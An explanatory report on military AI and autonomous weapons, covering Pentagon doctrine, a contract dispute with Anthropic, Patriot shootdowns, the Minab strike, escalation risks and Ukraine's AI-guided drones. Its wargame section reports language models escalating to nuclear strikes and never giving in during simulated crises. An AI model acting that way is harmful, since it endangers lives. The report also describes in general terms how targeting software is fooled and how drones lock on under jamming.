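In April 2026, two months before Trump's memorandum, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg News reported in June after seeing the document. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates an action, with systems in which AI initiates the action and a person monitors it. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may even require "completely autonomous systems".

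Here an official document follows the reasoning of the security dilemma, treating rivals' progress as a reason to give up some human control. But the doctrine describes what the future "may" require and approves no weapon. The chapter also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not provide. Another part of the revision gives more attention to reducing harm to civilians.

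A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This could be accurate, and so could the doctrine, because the reply describes current practice and the doctrine is about the future. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical, and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not a human in the loop. The Pentagon could therefore change the practice the official described without violating the directive.

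The Pentagon appears to have prepared the argument for removing human approval from offensive weapons, but no reports had shown the United States deploying a fully autonomous one by July 2026, according to Just Security. The Pentagon had not directly denied deploying one.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Some limits on military AI come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out using them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. But in his January memo, Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

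Anthropic refused to remove its limits. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal court then issued an injunction against the designation.

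Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force, Bloomberg reported. The government's answer was mainly about who has authority over the use of AI. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

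Anthropic and the Pentagon each have a reasonable concern. A commander would not want a supplier to be able to forbid a lawful operation during a war, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. But a lawful use may still be unsafe, and the people who built a model may know better than its buyers how it fails. Both sides also have interests to protect, since Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution and the Pentagon wants as few restrictions as possible on what it buys.

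The injunction blocked the designation but did not settle whether the Pentagon must accept limits like Anthropic's in its contracts. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as supplying AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that insists on limits like Anthropic's now risks losing its government business. Such limits matter for testing because they are a safeguard outside the Pentagon's own chain of approval, and the department is trying to do without them.

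### What works against haste

Militaries have their own reasons to test, since an unreliable drone harms its owner first. Scharre notes that equipment built to military standards is often sturdier than the commercial equivalent, even if that makes it bulkier or harder to use. But the V-22 programme had the same incentives and still put its funding deadline ahead of testing.

War can also test weapons faster than any official trial. Crews learn within days whether a drone can get through jamming, and engineers can send out a fix soon after. Hegseth wants to copy this by putting AI tools in operators' hands and collecting feedback "within days not years". However, combat reveals some faults much better than others. A crew will notice if its drone fails to reach the enemy, but it may never learn that the drone hit a civilian lorry, particularly if jamming cut the video and the explosion destroyed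 the onboard record.

Even without tests, an order to hurry may not produce weapons quickly. In his August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his example. He draws on interviews and his own experience as an Army aviation officer. The bottlenecks include entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy, a weakened industrial base and technical limits. Building many drones would require replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements do not yet exist. Today's drones also still need a lot of help from their pilots.

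Steckler expects these obstacles to remain serious in peacetime and even in a limited war. A total war against a country such as China would reduce most of them, partly because officials would speed up reviews. The models of technology races similarly predict the least caution when defeat looks worst.

The bottlenecks offer limited reassurance because some are much easier to remove than others. Waiving a review takes only an official's signature, whereas making more motors may require a new factory. A department under pressure may therefore cut its safeguards first, even if they cause little of the delay. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight without eliminating them. He warns that gutting its testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI at all.

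### Cuts made and cuts announced

The best-documented cuts are to the staff who check weapons. Hegseth's order to shrink the test office and the empty posts in the responsible AI division both reduce the Pentagon's ability to find faults, although neither can be tied to a particular weapon or to fear of a rival. The shortening of legal and safety reviews for counter-drone weapons is slightly less certain. Hegseth has ordered it, but the order does not show how long lawyers now take or what they miss.

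Most of the remaining evidence concerns what is allowed or planned. The waiver board has power over departmental rules, the directive is due for a rewrite, and the targeting doctrine allows for a future without human approval. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the office preparing the new autonomous warfare command will try out a buying process that emphasises "rapid testing and fielding". Rapid testing could mean more trials in less time, or fewer trials. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, so the office faces the kind of deadline that hurt the V-22.

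For that aircraft, auditors could compare 103 planned tests with 33 completed ones. No comparable public count has emerged for an American autonomous weapon, and one is unlikely to appear unless Congress demands it or something goes wrong, because the Pentagon is silent about its reviews. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. If those details included how many trials were planned and how many were completed, Congress could spot a shortfall before a crash.

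## How hasty fielding leads to accidents and escalation

A weapon that skips some of its trials may still work, but it can cause accidents or escalation when it meets untested conditions, its crew trusts it too much, an enemy deceives it, or it and an opposing weapon react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Official inquiries have explained how unfamiliar conditions and misplaced trust have already led to deaths. The evidence on deception and runaway reactions comes mostly from exercises, wargames and a stock-market crash.

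### Conditions that the tests left out

Recognition software learns from example pictures. It picks up whatever features separate the tanks from the lorries in those pictures, which may include the season, the camera angle or the mud on the tracks. When these change, the software usually still gives an answer, sometimes with a high confidence score, and a weapon set to attack above a certain score will attack. Soldiers generally know when they cannot make out a shape in fog, but software may not detect that its answer is unreliable unless its makers have built and tested a way for it to do so and hold back.

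Maven, the Pentagon's advisory targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. A trial held only on clear days would not have revealed that drop. The software has probably improved since then.

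Trials also can't easily reproduce the mix of friends and enemies that a weapon will meet. This mattered in Iraq in 2003, when there were many allied aircraft in the sky and very few Iraqi missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile battery that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three airmen, Fox News reported.

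The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's own radar was an obvious target, so the crew fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* explains that the system judged targets partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile found around the world, not only those Iraq might have had, and the Tornado fitted them as it descended to land.

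The battery's crew had few ways to check. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's did not answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a power failure was the likely cause, and that the equipment seemed to the airmen to be working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. No single cause was to blame, as the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament.

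(Reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" can mislead. In Patriot jargon, the phrase means that a battery is working without its usual link to headquarters. A person still decided to fire at the Tornado.)

On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 as Lieutenant Nathan White flew it back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how a commander, seeing an apparent missile, ordered the launchers readied. They were set to fire automatically, so they fired once ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot.

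The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft. This matches the public count of nine Iraqi missiles and two allied fighters, or 2 of 11 engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted about 41,000 allied flights, so the two errors amount to only about 0.005% of flights. Both figures are accurate. There were so few enemy targets in the sky that even a very rare mistake could account for a large share of the shots.

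Ordinary testing could hardly measure an error that rare. If each flight counts as one trial, the makers would need about 61,000 flights without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1 in 20,500.

However, tests had already revealed the underlying weakness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to a July 2003 Army briefing, past exercises in the region had shown that crews could positively identify too few aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* recounts that the Defense Science Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never been robustly fixed. The Army needed to act on the trials it had already done, and more trials might not have saved the three airmen.

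After the deaths, the Army briefing recommended running the batteries manually, setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft and keeping batteries in contact with headquarters. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets. The Army did not begin operational tests of a version of the system meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks until September 2016, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, though earlier versions may also have helped.

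### Why people stop checking

Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily "automation bias". Even careful people can develop it. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, an operator who checks every answer will usually find no error. The operator then checks less, especially when time is short, and accepts the wrong answer along with the right ones.

Militaries sometimes train crews to act on an automated weapon's output without questioning it. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew that stopped to question each track might die. The same procedures were dangerous in a war with nine enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. A hurried programme makes this worse, because crews who receive a weapon before practising with it see it work long before they learn the conditions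 in which it fails.

Requiring human approval is therefore only a partial safeguard. The Tornado's attackers had a person in the loop, but that person had a minute to decide, saw the wrong label for the aircraft and had no independent source of information. For approval to be useful, the person giving it needs enough time, a second source and some freedom to refuse.

### What is known about Minab

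On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen in advance, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon. The strike has entered the debate over autonomous weapons because the United States used Maven to help select targets in Iran, as *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes.

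In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, had not verified it adequately, and had failed to update its targeting information. The findings do not establish that AI caused the failure to check.

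The Pentagon's own inquiry into the Minab school strike began in March. In October, officials were planning to withhold its report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry found several causes, including over-reliance on AI. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed a military compound. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's report, adds that no one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the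 first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Other accounts attribute less of the error to the software. Palantir, which makes the Maven system, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Three sources later told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, officers had already been warned about the problem that others expected Maven to flag.

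AI's part in the strike will remain unproven at least until the Pentagon publishes its report. If Bloomberg's sources are correct, the fault was that people skipped a check because they thought a program was doing it. A careful analyst who saw only the main database would also have mistaken the school for a military compound.

### How an enemy can deceive a weapon

An enemy who wants to fool a weapon first has to learn which features its software responds to. The enemy then hides those features or puts them on something else, so the weapon misses its target or attacks the wrong one.

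Hiding from automatic detection can be easy. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* recounts an exercise in which engineers spent days training a robot to detect approaching US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen, some by somersaulting and two by creeping up under a cardboard box. The engineers had trained the robot on people walking, and it detected none of the eight. Ordinary camouflage has a similar effect in Ukraine. One Ukrainian told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

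False targets are more dangerous to bystanders. An army could make a civilian bus look like a missile launcher to an enemy's autonomous weapon, then blame the enemy for the attack. Captured weapons make this easier, because anyone who can read a weapon's code can test disguises on a computer until one works. Ukrainian investigators were able to read the code in a Russian drone because it was unencrypted.

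A trick that fools one drone should fool every drone running the same software. Decoys fool people too, but a trick that deceives one crew may not deceive the next. Testers can look for weaknesses in the software by playing the enemy, though even thorough testers cannot try a disguise that the enemy invents later. A hurried programme will give them less time to look.

### When machines react to each other

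On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission describes how automated traders contributed to the crash.

An investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the stock market. The fund set the program to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Prices fell further, and many other buyers withdrew.

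Then the futures exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, including some in which shares sold for a cent.

None of the programs had to malfunction for this to happen. The fund's program did what its instructions required, and so, as far as anyone could tell, did the others. (American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing large fake orders that day, though experts dispute how much he contributed. Deception and runaway reactions can therefore occur together.)

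Armed machines could get into a similar loop. Suppose states A and B both have border drones that return fire automatically. Each shot from B draws *a* shots from A, and each shot from A draws *b* shots from B, so each full exchange multiplies the amount of fire by *ab*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.6, the fire grows by 20% each time. At one exchange a second, it would be about 38 times as heavy after 20 seconds, before most officers could work out what was happening. If *b* were 0.4, the fire would die away.

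These numbers are invented, but they show why neither state could rule out the danger by testing only its own weapons. Whether the fighting grows depends on the product of *a* and *b*, and each state keeps its own number secret. B's engineers might think their drones were restrained because they fire fewer shots than they receive, even if the fighting would grow.

War also has no equivalent of the trading halt that ended the flash crash. An exchange can halt trading because all trades pass through it and traders have accepted its rules. The halt stops everyone at once, so no trader loses by obeying it. No authority can stop two hostile armies' drones at once, and a state that paused only its own would leave itself exposed. Deaths also can't be reversed afterwards the way an exchange can cancel trades. Hotlines between governments may help, but conversation is slow compared with automated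 fire. It is more reliable for each state to build limits into its own weapons, such as a cap on how many shots a drone may return without a person's approval. But a state that fears being slower than its rival has a reason to leave such limits out.

There is no well-documented case of autonomous weapons starting a spiral of escalation. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot radar wrongly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar in response. The exchange ended there because only one side was automated and both were American.

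### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong and colleagues, published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future crisis in East Asia. Players acted as governments, and both sides had many autonomous systems. They could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and some gave them more to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

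The game shows that people can stumble into such a spiral, but not how likely it is. RAND did not run matching games without automation, so it could not measure how much of the escalation came from speed. The game's designers also had to decide how the machines would behave, and real machines might behave differently.

Other researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published by Rivera and colleagues in January 2024. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight nations for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions that ranged from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few simulations ended in nuclear strikes. The most erratic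 model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which makes it unsuitable as a real adviser.

Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison later in 2024. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or the scenario would push anyone towards war. They gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating teams of experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed with the details of the scenario.

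In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on a test of more capable models, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew time was running out. The models could explain their strategies at length, so the escalation was not simply the confusion of a weak model. But they may have treated the crises as games to win, and companies have since replaced all three with newer versions.

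All three studies test language models as advisers rather than as controllers of weapons. A drone's recognition program does not assess national strategy, and someone must still agree to a strike that a language model recommends. The studies matter for autonomous weapons mainly if leaders use such models to decide how freely the weapons may fire, or how to respond when a weapon makes a mistake.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

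Uncrewed weapons could also make crises safer, because a government that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge or prisoners to rescue. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave groups of players nearly the same crisis, except that the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft in some games and a drone in others. Players who lost a drone generally responded with less force. Because little else differed between the games, they give better evidence of cause than RAND's single scenario.

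A real case followed the same pattern. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian sites, then called them off. He said the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

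But the same incident suggests that using drones can also make shootdowns more likely. An Iranian commander said that an American aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If he was telling the truth, Iran was more willing to shoot at the drone because it had no crew. Lin-Greenberg also expects governments to send drones on missions that they would not risk with a crew. If losing a drone were a tenth as likely to start a war as losing a crew, but drones led to 20 times as many shootdowns, the total risk of war would double.

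These cases also do not test autonomy. People flew the Global Hawk from the ground, and the players in Lin-Greenberg's games decided for themselves how to respond, whereas RAND's players had machines that responded first. The two results are therefore compatible. Losing a drone gives leaders a reason for restraint, but they can act on it only if their other weapons do not respond before they decide.

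The loss of a machine is likely to calm a crisis if nobody died, if its owner can do without it, and if people have hours to choose a response. All three conditions held in 2019. The danger is much greater if the machine has killed someone, since the victims' government will not care that the attacker had no crew. It is also greater if the loss leaves a country unable to detect incoming missiles, because its leaders may think a larger attack has begun. And if hundreds of drones on each side can return fire by themselves, the fighting may kill people before either government learns that it has lost a drone.

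## How autonomous weapons reach smaller states

A state without a great power's budget can still acquire weapons with some autonomy. It can buy them from an exporter, build them from commercial parts and copied software, receive them from a patron, or develop them during a war. Most of the weapons that spread this way are remotely piloted drones and drones with terminal guidance, while drones that choose their own targets are rarer.

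### Buying from an exporter

Apart from the United States, the best-known sellers of armed drones and loitering munitions are Israel, Turkey, Iran and China. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, more than half of them from China. People flew almost all of these drones by remote control. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said Chinese companies were advertising drones that could carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy. Advertisements are weak evidence of what a drone can do, especially when described by an official from a rival country.

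The buyer gets a finished weapon, spare parts and some training. It usually does not get the source code or the images used to train the software, so it needs the seller's help whenever the enemy fields a new vehicle or jammer. The buyer also has to stay on good terms with the seller's allies. In the 1990s, China bought the Harpy, a radar-hunting loitering munition, from Israel. When China sent parts back for maintenance in 2004, the United States suspected an upgrade and pressed Israel not to return them.

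Azerbaijan got more from the weapons it imported than most buyers do. In autumn 2020 it defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, using Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions such as the Harop. It flew old biplanes without crews over the front to make Armenian air defences fire and reveal their positions, then attacked those defences with drones. Azerbaijan published many videos of the strikes.

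Videos from the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war showed Azerbaijani drones hitting tanks, launchers and trenches, but they showed little about how autonomous the drones were. Crews piloted the TB2s and chose their targets. It is less clear how autonomously the Harops operated, because a Harop can home in on a radar's signal by itself or let an operator pick a target on a video feed. The war is also a poor example of a weak state beating a strong one, because Azerbaijan had Turkey's backing and a military budget about three times Armenia's.

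The evidence from Libya has the same gap. The UN panel that reported on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone there did not describe a specific attack in which the drone chose the target, or say that the drone had killed anyone. The panel had stronger evidence about the export, and found that Turkey had broken a UN arms embargo by supplying the drone.

### Commercial parts and copied software

A state that cannot buy a finished autonomous weapon can buy most of the parts. Terminal guidance requires a camera, a small computer and software, and some of the software is free. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, found that Ukrainian engineers were using open-source image-recognition software and a free autopilot called ArduPilot. The tracking software in one American reconnaissance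 drone used in Ukraine was first developed to let consumer drones follow athletes.

Engineers can copy the hardware of a rival's drone within weeks, but encryption makes the software much slower to copy, according to CSIS. A program that recognises vehicles in general still needs recent aerial pictures of the enemy's vehicles, including any camouflage their crews have added. One Ukrainian kit, trained on public data, can identify tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Identifying civilian vehicles could help a drone avoid them or attack them, since soldiers drive civilian cars too.

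Builders also depend on their parts suppliers, and China has banned the sale of key drone components and microelectronics to Ukraine. CSIS reports that adapting the same kit to each new drone model takes several weeks to a month of work, and *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that Ukrainian forces used 400 types of drone in a single month.

### Help from a patron

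In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay for 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukraine under a $50 million contract, Euromaidan Press reported, citing the Financial Times. The kits recognise and follow objects without satellite navigation or a radio link, and are mainly meant to help drones intercept Russian long-range drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon supercharges Ukraine's drones with 33,000 AI guidance systems*. They cost about $1,500 each, while one Ukrainian company's module costs $50 to $100, though the two products may not be equivalent and the contract may cover more than hardware.

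Patrons can also send instructors. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Russia had begun training Venezuelan forces to fly small attack drones. These skills are more durable than a stock of drones because the patron cannot take them back. A force that relies on donated kits is less secure, since the patron can delay the next delivery or attach conditions to it, and a foreign company controls the updates.

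### Development during a war

Ukraine has used all the other routes, but it now makes most of its drones itself. Its drone industry lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the full-scale invasion. In 2023 it made a profit of over 4.6 billion hryvnias on revenues of more than 44 billion (about $1.2 billion). The Polish research centre OSW (2025) partly credits state grants and defence ministry orders.

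A country at war gets feedback and footage that no exporter sells. Crews report within days whether a change works, and every flight is filmed. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has used this footage to build a dataset of 5 million labelled frames on which companies can train their software, according to the ministry's *Smart weapons*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI-enabled drones, but the country lacks time, soldiers and a secure supply of parts.

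### How a drone finishes its strike under jamming

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Jammers block the pilot's signal by broadcasting noise on the same radio frequency. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect the area within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target. A drone flying at 80 km/h needs about 9 to 14 seconds to cross that distance, and without a pilot it will probably miss. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers can also cut the signal.

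Terminal guidance gets the drone across the gap:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area. If the signal weakens on the way, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it is clear of the jamming.
2. The pilot sees a truck on the screen and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck.
3. One program follows the truck in the picture while another flies the drone towards it. The drone has locked on from outside the jammed area, so losing the signal no longer stops it.
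4. If the signal survives, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot. Otherwise the drone finishes the strike alone.

The same software also helps with moving targets because it runs on the drone, avoiding the delay in sending video to the pilot. That delay can be two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres.

The maker of the $50 to $100 module says it adds 10% to the cost of a drone and makes strikes two to four times as effective, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*. If the price and percentage are right, the drone costs $500 to $1,000.

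### Hit rates with and without guidance

People from several Ukrainian units and companies told CSIS that guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones a crew needs for each hit from about seven to fewer than two.

Those figures exaggerate the benefit for a good pilot. According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most FPV units were hitting 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. The official expected AI to raise the rate to about 80%, which would roughly double an experienced crew's hit rate and increase a beginner's eightfold. CSIS adds that soldiers can learn to use the guidance in a day or less. The main effect of the guidance may therefore be to let an army short of skilled pilots use more of its recruits.

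None of these rates comes from a trial that sent guided and unguided drones against the same targets. Crews may save their guided drones for particular jobs, which would distort the comparison either way. A "hit" also means that the drone landed within a reasonable distance, so it might disable a tank without destroying it. Soldiers also disagree about how well AI guidance works. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) quotes one pilot as saying that he could not have hit what seemed to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI. Another, whose brigade had tested the technology earlier in the war, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and coped badly with vehicles on rough ground.

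In 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence tested guidance systems from seven companies. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed.

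This was a fairer comparison than any manufacturer's brochure offers, because every team faced the same task. But three attempts can't confirm a hit rate of 70–80%. A system that hit only half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing. The published scenario also includes no jamming, camouflage or civilian vehicles.

### How many Ukraine uses

Ukraine has not published a count of the AI-guided drones it fielded in 2025 or 2026, so any estimate of the scale has to rely on partial figures.

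| Period | Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 | AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly 2 million built | Purchases begun |
| 2025 | About 1 million | AI-guided drones, half of planned purchases | Analyst's estimate of an aim |
| 2025 | 33,000 | Guidance kits from the Pentagon contract | Ordered |
| Roughly June to August 2026 | Over 10,000 | Hornet loitering munitions | Used, most with AI guidance |

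The 2024 figure is probably too low, because one Ukrainian company alone had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, gave the estimate of a million to Breaking Defense (2025). Her estimate describes what she thought the military wanted to buy, and no public record shows that the military made those purchases.

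The Hornet figure is better because it counts weapons in use, though it rests on one unnamed defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). An American company makes the Hornet, which has a range of over 200 kilometres. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range drones like the Hornet.

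In September 2026 the ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the starting number. UA.News' *defense forces have struck more than 2 million enemy targets with drones* (2026) reports the ministry's figures for all verified drone strikes, which were about 105,800 in January and 252,460 in August. If the ministry was comparing those two months, AI guided at most about 25,000 of the January strikes, or 24%, because ten times any larger number would exceed the August total. AI's share of all strikes would have roughly quadrupled by August. The ministry, which wants every drone at the front to have AI, has an interest in showing progress, as does the state innovation agency that verifies the strikes.

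### Who still chooses the target

The ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. For short-range FPV drones, this fits what is known about how the guidance works. The pilot chooses a target, such as a truck, and then switches on the guidance, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

It is less clear whether longer-range drones count as autonomous weapons. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays the ministry's account that these drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. Yet Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt for Russian supply trucks" as far as 100 miles from the front. Whether the Hornet counts depends on whether an operator confirms each truck or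 only assigns a stretch of road.

In *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert says he thinks the operator will remain necessary, but he describes something close to full autonomy. To deal with a loss of contact, he says, the operator can first guide the drone to the target's area, and the drone then finds and identifies the target by itself. He warns that an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or Ukraine's own troops.

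Air defence has also become more automated. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that a drone had shot down a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, with 95% of the engagement automated and a single click from the operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026).

Ukraine's policy is to keep human approval, while Russia seems to have tested a drone at Zaporizhzhia that worked without it. This is some evidence that wartime pressure does not affect every government equally, but it is weaker because no one outside the Ukrainian military has checked how crews use the Hornet.

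### Does cheap autonomy make states more equal?

A $100 module that turns a recruit into a decent drone pilot seems to help weaker states. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that cheap drones have already begun to make military reach less dependent on industrial size, giving smaller states and armed groups abilities that only major powers once had.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli had argued against this view in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They found that even rich countries struggled to develop military drones, and that using them required communications, bases, analysts and trained crews that most states lacked. The US Air Force, for example, said in 2011 that it needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

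In Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far the military must change its organisation, including its training, career paths and idea of what it is for. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and change, so very few navies have used them well. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, because it did not fit how they already fought. A young organisation may therefore adopt a cheap but disruptive innovation before a rich organisation does.

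Gilli and Gilli's finding still holds for long-range strikes. According to CSIS, the route of a Ukrainian drone deep into Russia usually has more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images and radar data. Allies share some of the intelligence used to plan the routes. But the finding applies poorly to FPV drones. A small crew can launch one without an airfield or satellite link, and terminal guidance removes the need for an unbroken radio signal and months of practice.

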